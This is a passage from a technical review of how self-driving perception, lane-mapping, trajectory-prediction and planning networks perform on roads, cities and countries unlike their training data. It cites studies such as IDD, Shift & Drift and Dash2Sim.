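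Even when trained on local data from Bhopal, one version of Utonia scored 88% for road but only 27% for other ground. The researchers blame gradual changes in height, which blur the boundaries between ground, road and vegetation. A village road with a packed-earth shoulder has the same kind of gradual edge.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, reports that foundation models have brought significant progress in labelling road scenes unlike those in the training data. The networks it compares were trained on computer-generated streets and tested on images from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from six continents. The comparison leaves out IDD, so it does not show whether a network trained on German streets would now beat the 34% of 2018.

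Results on laser scans were less encouraging. Utonia's score fell by 33 to 58 points when the test moved to Bhopal, while the 2018 Cityscapes network lost 42 points in India. The two tests used different sensors and classes, so their results do not form a trend, but they show that broad pre-training had not closed the gap for laser scans by late 2026. Neither study tested general-purpose vision-language models.

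A low score in a recent paper does not always mean the problem is hard. In *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, Renji, Kruthika and colleagues (2025) trained and tested five networks on IDD, and the best reached 65% on its seven broadest classes. Entrants in a 2018 competition had scored about 90% on the same classes. Renji and colleagues had limited hardware and shrank the images to 480 by 240 pixels for training.

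### Drawing boxes around vehicles

A detector draws a box around each vehicle and labels it. Its usual score is *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the annotator's box, measured as intersection over union, meets a set threshold. Average precision is higher when the detector finds more of the vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. The Bengaluru figures below are averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and over the vehicle classes.

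Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, collected 26,646 images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru, the current name of Bangalore. They took detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and measured them before and after further training on the Bengaluru images. The best detector scored 0.40 before and 0.67 after for cars, buses and trucks. Most of the gain came from the larger vehicles:

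| | COCO training only | With Bengaluru training |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Bus | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Truck | 0.31 | 0.67 |

These results are weak evidence about cars on Indian roads because the cameras look down from a height, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to that viewpoint. Differences in labeling may also have exaggerated the gap. The Bengaluru collection labels light goods vehicles separately from trucks, while COCO has one category for both. A detector trained on COCO would probably call a light goods vehicle a truck, which would be scored as a false positive.

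The comparison also leaves out two-wheelers, although they are among the most common vehicles in the images. COCO's boxes enclose only the motorcycle, while the Bengaluru boxes include the rider, so a detection that is correct under one rule could count as a miss under the other.

Detection in three dimensions also requires estimating an object's size. A laser scan of the back of a car gives little information about its length, so the network has to estimate it from the cars in its training data. Suppose a network trained where cars are large draws a box 4.8 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high, centred perfectly on a car that measures 3.8 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres. The intersection over union is 9.1 / 15.5, or 59%. That passes a threshold of 50% but fails one of 70%, so a test with the stricter threshold would record a miss even though the network had found the car.

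For *IDD-3D*, Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) drove around Hyderabad, India, with six cameras and a lidar and labelled 15,500 scans for three-dimensional detection. Some scans contain more than 50 vehicles and people, many of them close to the car. Training a detector on foreign data before training it on the Indian scans made little difference. A detector first trained on nuScenes, collected in Boston and Singapore, reached an average precision of 52.0 out of 100, compared with 50.0 for the same design without that earlier training. Earlier training on KITTI, collected in Karlsruhe, Germany, raised another design from 44.3 to 44.9. The researchers did not test a foreign detector without further training on Indian scans.

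The average gain from nuScenes was small, but scores for individual classes moved a lot in both directions. The score for buses rose from 59 to 78, while the score for pedestrians fell from 29 to 22. Dokania and colleagues point out that the foreign scans include measurements that theirs lack, such as the strength of each laser return, so the sensor may explain part of the result.

### Whose roads are in the data

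Unlike most countries with unstructured roads, India has several collections of road images and video. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, surveyed 78 such collections. Of the 59 with a named country, 19 include China, 18 the United States and 14 Germany. None includes any country in Africa, South America or Central Asia. Only five of the 78 are described as covering rural areas, and the survey lists detecting unsurfaced roads among the tasks still unexplored.

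Huang and colleagues selected collections for their relevance to road safety, so a region missing from their survey may still have data. *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, tests detectors on images from Almaty in Kazakhstan. Dokania and colleagues note that off-road collections also exist. But *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), which maps a wider set of 191 collections, finds much the same imbalance, with the United States, western Europe and East Asia dominating.

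Recordings of human driving are just as geographically concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that the dominant ones come mainly from a few American and European cities and Singapore. It warns that models trained on American highways may produce implausible behaviour in the dense, mixed traffic of South and Southeast Asia.

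Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) built the widest collection so far, *CROWD*, from video that drivers had already put on YouTube. They selected 36,204 hours of ordinary dashcam driving from 10,538 towns, cities and villages in 238 countries and territories. They excluded crashes and edited clips because widely shared dashcam videos tend to show unusual events.

Coverage is still uneven. The United States supplies 29% of the hours and Africa 3%. New York has 2,280 hours, more than twice as many as all of Africa. About half of the places have only one stretch of video. Alam and colleagues also exclude rural roads, so the collection adds many cities but few new types of road.

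CROWD's labels also limit its use as a test of recognition. They come from a detector trained on COCO, and nobody has corrected them by hand. Sharma and colleagues tested the same model, with the same kind of training, on the Bengaluru cameras, where it scored 0.39. COCO also has no category for auto-rickshaws. A dashcam has an easier view than a police camera, but testing a network against these labels would still partly measure its agreement with the detector, which may make the same mistakes. Alam and colleagues warn that the labels' accuracy may vary by country and advise researchers who need reliable labels to check them.

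### What else changes with the country

A network may score lower abroad because of the camera, which usually changes along with the roads. Cityscapes and IDD used calibrated cameras with little distortion, but BDD100K's images came from dashcams behind windscreens and include reflections and raindrops. Laser scans differ too. In the Bhopal study, points in the German scans are 10.6 centimetres apart on average, compared with 4.9 centimetres in the Bhopal scans, so Chauhan and colleagues do not base their argument on that comparison. The Paris-Lille scans provide stronger evidence, because they are denser than the Bhopal scans and a network trained on them still did badly in Bhopal.

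Annotators in two countries may also apply the same label differently. Varma and colleagues reduced this problem by having their annotators relabel Cityscapes images until they agreed with the original labels more than 95% of the time. But practising on Cityscapes could not settle where an Indian road ends. If an annotator marks a strip of packed earth as roadside and the network marks it as road, that counts as an error even where local drivers use the strip every day.

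How common a class is affects its score, even when the network's error rates are the same in both places. Suppose a network finds 90% of motorcycle pixels and wrongly labels 1% of all other pixels as motorcycle. If motorcycles fill 10% of the images, then out of every 100 pixels the network labels 9 motorcycle pixels correctly, misses 1 and adds 0.9 false ones. Its score is 9 / (9 + 1 + 0.9), or 83%. If motorcycles fill only 1%, the same error rates give 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.99), or 45%. This may be why the IDD network scored higher for bicycles in Cityscapes than in IDD, which contains very few bicycle pixels.

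The average also gives every class the same weight, regardless of its importance to a driver. Buildings, walls, fences, poles, vegetation and sky account for about a third of the Cityscapes network's 42-point loss in India. The score for people fell from 81% to 30%, but that accounts for only 3 of the 42 points, and the fall in the score for road accounts for less than 2. A network could therefore improve its average substantially by recognising Indian buildings while still mistaking the verge for road.

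A large loss in recognition may have only a small effect on the planned path. *CityGen* (2026) measured both by testing a system in one city after training it only in another. That system scored 43% for labelling a top-down view of the new city, while a system apparently trained on data from all the cities scored 76%. The difference in planning was much smaller. The first system's average path error was 1.05 metres, against 0.87 metres for the other, and its collision rate was 0.44%, against 0.37%.

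Better recognition did not always bring fewer collisions, either. When the researchers added artificial training images from the image generator DriveDreamer, the labelling score rose by a point, but the collision rate also rose, to 0.50%. Because collisions were so rare, some of that increase may be due to chance.

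## Experiments that change or remove lanes and road layout

When a network trained in Germany is tested in India, the roads, cameras and traffic all change, so a lower score does not show which change caused it. A more controlled experiment changes only the road, or the description of the road that the system receives. The experiments below all use recordings or simulation. Most give the system lanes that differ from those in its training data, and only a few remove lanes or information about them.

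### Networks that draw lane maps

Some systems use *online mapping*, which means they draw their own lane map while driving instead of relying on a stored HD map. A network turns images from cameras around the car into a plan of the nearby road, usually 60 metres by 30, showing lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. In principle, this would let a car drive on streets that nobody has mapped.

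The usual score is mean average precision, as for vehicle detectors, but it is calculated on lines instead of boxes and reported on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a threshold. The score is averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and over the three types of line.

Most tests use nuScenes or Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities. Both datasets were designed mainly for detecting vehicles and predicting their movements, and each recorded drive is assigned to either training or testing. This split is fair for vehicles, which are rarely in the same place on two drives, but lane lines don't move, and the recording cars used the same streets many times. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that over 80% of nuScenes test images and over 40% of Argoverse 2 test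 images came from within five metres of a training image.

A network can therefore score well by recognising a building or a traffic sign and reproducing the map paired with it in training. For example, a network called MapTR correctly drew a road edge outside the view of all its cameras and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses only the current images, so it could not have relied on earlier views from the same drive. When it was trained on other streets, it failed to draw these lines.

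Lilja and colleagues redivided the data so that the training and test streets were in the same cities but did not overlap, then retrained several networks. Scores fell by more than 35 points on average on nuScenes and by 12 on Argoverse 2. The researchers also trained a newer version, MapTRv2, on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by no more than 0.7 on the new one, because the extra images mostly helped it memorize the training streets.

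Other researchers have repeated the comparison with the nuScenes streets divided differently. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden*, report that MapTRv2's score fell from 61.5 to 36.6. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, report 28.9 for the same network and streets, and also give a score for districts left out of the training data.

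| Where the test images come from | Crossings | Lane dividers | Road boundaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly streets used in training | 59.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Other streets (Kim and colleagues) | 37.2 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| Other streets (Liu and colleagues) | 14.7 | 28.7 | 43.3 | 28.9 |
| Other districts (Liu and colleagues) | 18.9 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 21.8 |

The two studies differ mainly on pedestrian crossings. In both, the score for lane dividers fell by more than half on other streets, while the score for road boundaries fell by a quarter to a third. The smaller drop for boundaries is mildly encouraging for unmarked roads, where the edge is the only one of these lines present. However, a kerb is easier to see than the edge of a gravel track. On Argoverse 2, Liu and colleagues found no such difference between dividers and boundaries.

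The test in the last row is milder than a test in a new city, although papers describe it as one. The test districts, Queenstown and Holland Village, are both in Singapore, and the training data included Boston and another part of Singapore.

The gap remains in newer networks that score higher overall. The network in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which also receives an aerial photograph of the area, scored 84.4 on the original division and 54.7 on separate streets. Within the original division, it scored only 54.0 on images from outside the training area. This suggests that overlap with the training area explains most of the gap, rather than the new test streets being harder to draw.

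Many researchers now train and test on separate streets. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues as its main test, and the new collection in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) withholds all maps of its test areas. Papers still report scores on the older splits for comparison with earlier work. *ReSMap* (2026) reports 84.9 on the original nuScenes split but warns that this score may overstate performance on new streets.

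A network trained on one collection and tested on another also loses accuracy because the cameras differ. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *GenMapping* that mapping networks learn to judge distance with particular cameras and misplace lines when the cameras change. Training and testing within one collection largely avoids this problem.

### Memory of places and memory of road shapes

A network might do badly on a new street because the landmarks it learned to associate with a map are missing, or because the road has an unfamiliar shape. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) presents a way to measure these two effects separately.

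For every test image, they first calculated the distance to the place where the nearest training image was taken, and the difference in shape between the true map of the scene and the most similar map in the training data. To compare two maps, they paired lines of the same type, one from each map, and measured the *Fréchet distance* between the lines in each pair. If a person walks along one line and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. The difference in shape is the average of these distances, with a fixed penalty for any line without a partner.

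The two quantities tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.72 on nuScenes, because images taken close together show much the same road. Comparing near images with far ones would therefore mix the effects of place and shape.

To isolate the effect of remembering places, Hubbertz and colleagues split the test images into those within five metres of a training image and those farther away. They selected images from each group so that road shapes were equally familiar in both. They then compared the groups' median error, measured as the Fréchet distance between a drawn line and the true one. If the median were 2.0 metres in the near group and 2.5 in the far group, the place score would be 25%, the increase from near to far.

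To isolate memory of shapes, the researchers used only the far images, sorted them by difference in shape and fitted a straight line to the errors. A shape score of 20% means the error grows by 0.2 metres for every extra metre of difference in shape.

They tested four networks. These are the results for the original divisions, in per cent:

| Network | Place, nuScenes | Place, Argoverse 2 | Shape, nuScenes | Shape, Argoverse 2 |
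|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 24 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| MapTRv2 | 25 | 7 | 21 | 11 |
| MapQR | 57 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| MGMap | 33 | 22 | 24 | 11 |

All four networks showed both effects. The Argoverse 2 figures for MapTR and MGMap are identical to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. For individual nuScenes images, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with difference in shape (0.57) than with distance from the training data (0.38).

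Hubbertz and colleagues also split each collection so that the road shapes in training and testing were as different as possible. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64 on the original split, 50 or 58 on separate streets, depending on how they were chosen, and 34 on the most different shapes. Part of the last drop may be due to the test itself, since unusual roads are probably harder to draw. The median error rose much less, from 2.4 metres on the harder set of separate streets to 2.6 on the most different shapes. On nuScenes, the score was no worse on unfamiliar shapes (28) than on separate streets (25 or 29).

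In a last experiment, the researchers removed training images whose maps nearly duplicated those of other images and retrained MapTRv2. On the streets chosen by Lilja and colleagues, it scored 25.0 with all the images, 26.5 with 59% of them and 25.1 with 43%. On another set of streets kept out of training, keeping 46% of the images lowered the score only from 28.5 to 28.2. More than half of the nuScenes training images therefore added almost nothing to the model's performance on new streets, which is further evidence that the variety of training images matters more than their number.

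Removing images based on road shape worked slightly better than removing them at random, but only while most of the images remained. With 8% of the images left, random selection scored higher on the original nuScenes split (31.7 compared with 28.5), where it probably covers more of the streets that reappear in the test set.

These experiments measure how well networks draw unfamiliar lanes, because the roads come from cities with lane maps. The scores do not show whether a network would correctly leave out lane dividers on a gravel road or add them where they would normally be.

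### Bent roads and the prediction of other vehicles

A self-driving system also has to predict where other vehicles will go. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested whether networks that make these predictions use the map of the road ahead or mostly extend each vehicle's recent movement. The networks predict a vehicle's next three seconds of movement from its previous two seconds and a map of the lanes. On the original roads, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, they almost never predicted a path that left the road.

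The researchers bent the road in each recorded scene. They left it unchanged behind the vehicle and for the first five metres ahead. Beyond that, they moved each point of the map sideways by an amount that depended on its distance. This produced a single turn, two turns in opposite directions or a series of ripples. In one example, the road swings 12 metres to the side and back about every 59 metres.

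A bend that no car could follow would be an unfair test. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius R without sliding is

v_max = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road, set at 0.7, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, this is about 42 km/h. If the recorded vehicle was going faster than its bend allowed, the researchers slowed it down.

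The researchers tried up to 60 bends on each scene and kept the one that led to the worst predictions. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which at least one point of the predicted path was off the road.

| Predictor | Original roads | Worst bend found |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 82 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 63 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 |

The table counts only the worst bend for each scene, so LaneGCN's 66% is not its failure rate on winding roads in general. With only the gentlest bends, its failure rate was 8%. The rule-based method never failed, which shows that a car could have followed the bends.

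Bahari and colleagues suggest that the networks had little need of the map in training, because a vehicle's motion over the last two seconds is usually enough to predict the next three. When the road ahead is bent, that motion is no longer enough. This explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, would make the failure a case of shortcut learning. They also searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads and found real places where LaneGCN predicted a path off the road. They give examples but no failure rate for these places. Further training on a mixture of original and bent roads reduced LaneGCN's failure rate on bent roads from 66% to 46% without making it less accurate on the original roads.

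Later studies repeated the test on other predictors. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), 66% of the paths predicted by the HPTR network left the road on bent versions of 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) found a smaller effect when it averaged over bends of different kinds and sharpness. The paper's measure of off-road prediction for the Wayformer network rose from 2.7 to 8.9 on nuScenes and from 0.7 to 4.2 on Argoverse 2.

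The most effective fixes make predictions depend more closely on the map. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes each path by its position relative to a lane, which cut off-road predictions by more than 90%. The 2025 study used road boundaries instead and reduced the off-road rate to 1%.

In all these tests, the predictor still received an accurate map of the bent road. The tests show that learned predictors can fail on lanes of an unfamiliar shape, and that making predictions follow the lanes prevents most of the failures. Where there are no lanes to map, a method like the one in *Stay on Track* has nothing to follow. It could also do harm on a marked avenue where motorcycles ride between the lanes, because it would predict that the motorcycles will stay within them.

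### Planners with less lane information

In the CARLA simulator, many driving networks receive their route as points about 30 metres apart at the centre of the correct lane. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why networks trained by imitation could complete long routes in CARLA without accumulating steering errors.

The researchers trained two versions of a network called TransFuser, which uses a camera and lidar. One version received the route points, while the other received only commands such as "follow the lane" or "turn right at the next junction", which give the direction but not the position of the lane. Both versions drove 16 routes in two towns that were not in their training data. The researchers trained each version three times and tested each trained network three times.

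| | Route points | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 84% | 56% |
| Departures from the route per km | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Driving score | 39 | 32 |

A departure means the car took a wrong turn or ended up more than 30 metres from its lane. The difference in driving score is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the difference in route completion is much clearer. Adding recovery practice to the command-only version's training data did not increase its route completion.

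To find out how the route points helped, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and examined the path the network then planned. TransFuser and another network, LAV, both steered towards the nearest route point. Every point lies at the centre of a lane, so this brought the car back and removed the accumulated error. But when the next point was beyond a corner, steering straight for it could take the car across the corner and into the oncoming lane.

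In one such case, TransFuser labelled the road ahead quite accurately but still planned a path that left its lane. The researchers suspected that averaging the internal image of the scene discarded information about where things were. Replacing the averaging with a step that kept positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and halved collisions with fixed objects. Recognising gravel roads better would therefore not be enough if the planner made little use of that information.

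The experiment removed information about where the lanes were, but the lanes were still visible to the camera. An ordinary navigation map could supply route points for a village road, but they might be several metres off and would not show where across the road's width it is safe to drive. A network that steers towards them could drive towards the ditch.

Dauner and colleagues removed more, because without the lane centreline their simple network had no information about the road. Adding the centreline greatly improved the network's open-loop score, which measures how well it predicts where a human would drive, but raised its closed-loop score, which measures how well it drives, only from about 50 to about 53. A planner with no knowledge of the road can therefore score 50, which suggests that the closed-loop test is lenient, perhaps because each run lasts only 15 seconds.

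Rule-based planners made much better use of the centreline. Dauner and colleagues built one that considers 15 paths at each moment, combining five speeds with three positions, which are on the centreline and one metre to either side. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path and chooses the one that does best on safety, progress and comfort. It scored 92 or 93 in closed loop, while the best learned planner scored 73. A version that added a learned correction to the later part of the path won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

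This planner needs a centreline to produce a path, and it never plans a path more than a metre to either side of that line. On the gravel road to the clinic, someone would have to draw a centreline for it, and a metre would often be too little to get round a parked lorry. Its high score depends on a simulator that supplies an exact map and the exact positions of all other road users.

### Hidden and missing markings

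Road paint can also be present but hidden from view. Kim and colleagues tested mapping networks on nuScenes images in which a vehicle or pedestrian was within 2.5 metres of the car. MapTRv2's score fell from 61.5 on all test images to 47.1 on these. Most of the loss came from pedestrian crossings, where the score fell from 59.8 to 24.1. The score for lane dividers hardly changed, from 62.4 to 62.2.

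The network may have extended each divider from its visible part. It may also have memorized some dividers, because this test used the original data split, in which most test streets also appear in the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence that MapTRv2 could locate hidden lanes on a new street.

Kim and colleagues built a network that combines several recent images, so that a line visible a moment ago can fill a gap in the current view. Its score fell only from 69.8 to 63.8 on the crowded images. But in one example, where vehicles hid a road boundary in every image, it first drew the boundary roughly and then removed it. Earlier images would help just as little on a long stretch of worn paint.

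Lane-keeping assistance usually relies on a camera and a network that detects painted lines. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 public datasets for training such networks. Most show marked motorways and city streets. TuSimple, one of the most widely used, consists of images of American highways in good weather. Several datasets include some images with no lanes. CULane labels markings hidden by traffic, so that a network can learn to estimate their position from the visible parts. The review leaves out datasets that label only the drivable surface, and those datasets may include more unmarked roads.

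Only one of the 20 datasets, SnowyLane, has snow covering the road. It contains 80,000 simulated images based on rural roads in southern Germany. Its scenes include roadside guide posts, which could help a detector work out where the lanes are under the snow. A dirt road has no lanes to recover, so a network for dirt roads would have to learn to find the usable surface. The closest match in the review is KITTI Road, which labels the area of the road instead of its lines. Unmarked city streets are one of the three categories in its 579 images.

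## Simulated driving in unfamiliar cities

Bending a road or withholding lane positions shows only how a network uses one kind of information. To measure how well a planner drives where junctions, crowds and local habits all differ from its training data, researchers develop it on some cities and test it in simulations of others.

In an early test of this kind with nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner called UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas, then tested it in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop score fell by 35% when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, and by 42% when simulated cars responded to it. It did worst in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

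### Five planners at five new sites

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro and colleagues, July 2026) compares more kinds of planner, using drone recordings from *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues, 2025). A drone films road users whom a car's own sensors would miss behind a lorry. This matters in a closed-loop test because a planner may steer into a space that a recording car could not observe, which the simulator would wrongly treat as empty.

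The researchers cut the recordings into 18-second scenarios and had a planner drive in place of one recorded car. The planner received three seconds of past movement and then drove for 15 seconds. The researchers discarded scenarios in which the recorded human collided, left the drivable area or made too little progress, and inspected the rest by eye. That left 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco.

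Each "city" is in fact a single site:

- Sindelfingen (490 scenarios) is a car park, where, according to *DeepUrban* (2026), irregular driving is common.
- Munich (205) is a junction beside a pedestrian area, with heavy crowds and jaywalking.
- Stuttgart (206) is a T-junction without traffic lights.
- Berlin (101) is a stretch of federal highway with a 50 km/h limit.
- San Francisco (180) is a steep junction without signals.

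None of the five planners was trained on data from these sites. PDM-Closed, by Dauner and colleagues, is a rule-based planner that chooses among 15 paths. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and PLUTO also refines its plans with hand-written rules. CaRL, by Jaeger and colleagues, was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100, with other traffic replayed from the recordings.

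| Planner | Method | nuPlan cities | New sites, overall | Sindelfingen | Munich | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
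| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
| Recorded human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

In the nuPlan cities, the planners scored within ten points of one another. At the new sites, CaRL's score fell by 21 points, PDM-Closed's by 45, and the three imitation planners' by between 50 and 56.

The overall score counts every scenario equally, so the car park makes up 41% of it. Without the car park, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed would shrink from 24.5 points to about 9, and in Munich the two score almost the same.

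PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned mostly from American streets, yet they did about as badly in San Francisco as in Germany, so an unfamiliar country explains little of the loss. The conversion from drone footage may have worsened their performance, since small differences in how the recordings track movement can affect a learned planner. Canevaro and colleagues did not measure that effect.

### Stalling and colliding

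Canevaro and colleagues conclude that the imitation planners fail dangerously, the rule-based planner fails by being too cautious, and the reinforcement-learning planner keeps most of its safety and progress. Their separate measures only partly support this. In the table, "barely moved" means the planner covered less than 20% of the human's distance, which sets the score for that scenario to zero.

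| Planner | At-fault collision | Barely moved | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| PlanTF | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| PLUTO | 11% | 47% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | 21% | 37% | 49% |
| CaRL | 11% | 9% | 83% |

The imitation planners collided more often on average, but Diffusion Planner accounts for most of the difference. PlanTF and PLUTO stalled even more often than PDM-Closed. CaRL collided exactly as often as PDM-Closed, so its higher score comes from driving further without extra collisions.

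In one scenario, a car has to turn right through a crowd of pedestrians. Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept going and collided, PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF never committed to the turn. In another, parked vehicles block the lane. Most planners waited behind them, but CaRL passed them in the oncoming lane. Its training reward drops to zero there, so it had apparently learned to give up some reward briefly to make progress later. PDM-Closed cannot do the same because it never plans a path more than a metre from the centreline.

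The simulator probably makes stalling more likely. A human driver gets through a crowd partly by inching forward until people make way, but nuPlan's replayed pedestrians don't move aside for the car.

### How the test design affects the scores

The new sites have looser scoring limits than the nuPlan cities. Canevaro and colleagues let the car stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area, halved the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds, and allowed harder braking and more driving against the traffic. The planners lost those points despite the looser limits, so the table may understate how much worse they drove. The 3-metre allowance also makes this a poor test of whether a planner can stay on a narrow road, such as the gravel road to the clinic, where a car that far past the edge would be in the ditch.

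The choice between replayed and reactive traffic changes the ranking. When simulated cars respond to the planner, PLUTO's overall score rises from 37 to 63 and its score in the car park rises from 12 to 50, while CaRL's overall score falls slightly, from 73 to 70. With reactive traffic, PLUTO is slightly ahead of CaRL in Berlin and San Francisco. CaRL has at-fault collisions in 16% of these scenarios, compared with 10% for PDM-Closed and 11% for PLUTO. The recorded human scores only 72 with reactive traffic and collides in 22% of scenarios, because the human's path stays fixed while the simulated cars behave differently from the real ones.

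CaRL is also the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison. Canevaro and colleagues offer three possible reasons for its success: its reward closely matches the test's scoring, it practised recovering from its own mistakes, and it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. They do not determine which matters most. If the main reason is the match with the scoring, the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

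In the benchmark, Stuttgart and San Francisco lack traffic signals, and people in Munich and the Sindelfingen car park often ignore the usual rules. The benchmark therefore covers two of the four kinds of missing structure, but not missing lane markings or missing paving. Every planner received the exact positions of other road users and an exact map of lane boundaries, centrelines and speed limits, even in the car park. This keeps perception errors from affecting the scores, but the scores do not measure how any planner would drive on a road with no lanes to map.

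### Noise in steering and acceleration

The benchmark's other track tests how well planners recover from small errors. Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to every acceleration and steering command, so the car never moved exactly as planned.

They used two kinds of noise. Independent noise is a fresh random error at every step, like jitter in the steering. Correlated noise pushes the car the same way for a while, as a crosswind or a misaligned wheel would. It follows

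x_{k+1} = x_k − θ x_k Δt + σ √Δt ε_k

where x_k is the error added at step k, Δt is the length of a step, σ sets the strength of the noise and ε_k is a new random number with a standard deviation of 1. The constant θ, set at 2 per second, pulls the error back towards zero. On average, 37% of a given error remains after half a second.

At the strongest setting, the independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² in acceleration and 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, per second in steering. Correlated noise with the same σ is only about half as large at any moment, because its standard deviation settles near σ / √(2θ). It still did more damage. These are the scores at the strongest setting, with replayed traffic:

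| Planner | nuPlan cities, no noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise | New sites, no noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

In one run with correlated noise, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic. CaRL, under the same kind of noise, stayed in the centre. Ross and Bagnell's bound describes this accumulation of error, which happened even though the imitation planners had trained on some examples of recovery.

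But unfamiliar states explain only part of the loss. PDM-Closed has no training recordings for the test states to differ from, and it still lost 22 points in the nuPlan cities. CaRL also had an advantage, because reinforcement learning randomly varies the policy's actions during training, much as this test does.

Both kinds of noise lowered every planner's score less at the new sites than in the nuPlan cities, in points and as a share of its score, although Canevaro and colleagues write that noise compounds the difficulty of the new sites. Correlated noise reduced Diffusion Planner's score by 41% in the nuPlan cities but by 20% at the new sites. A planner that has already stalled scores zero and cannot lose more, and the looser limits allow some drift.

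### Work zones

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the same planners on road works, using 2,201 scenes from 17 American cities that were reconstructed from dashcam videos and run in the nuPlan simulator. In a work zone, cones and barriers may close a lane and send traffic across a double yellow line, while the map still shows the old lanes. The road is still paved and most of its markings remain, but they no longer show where to drive.

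All the planners had trained on nuPlan or, in the case of PDM-Closed, follow fixed rules. Their closed-loop scores with replayed traffic were:

| Planner | Score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 18 | 4% |
| Diffusion Planner | 24 | 52% |
| PLUTO without its rules | 33 | 11% |
| PDM-Closed | 53 | 2% |
| PLUTO with its rules | 58 | 5% |

PlanTF again made little progress and Diffusion Planner again collided most, which suggests that these problems are persistent. The rules raised PLUTO's score by 25 points. Both studies found that PDM-Closed coped better with change than any planner trained purely by imitation. Ghosh and colleagues did not test a reinforcement-learning planner, so the evidence for CaRL's lead comes only from *Shift & Drift*.

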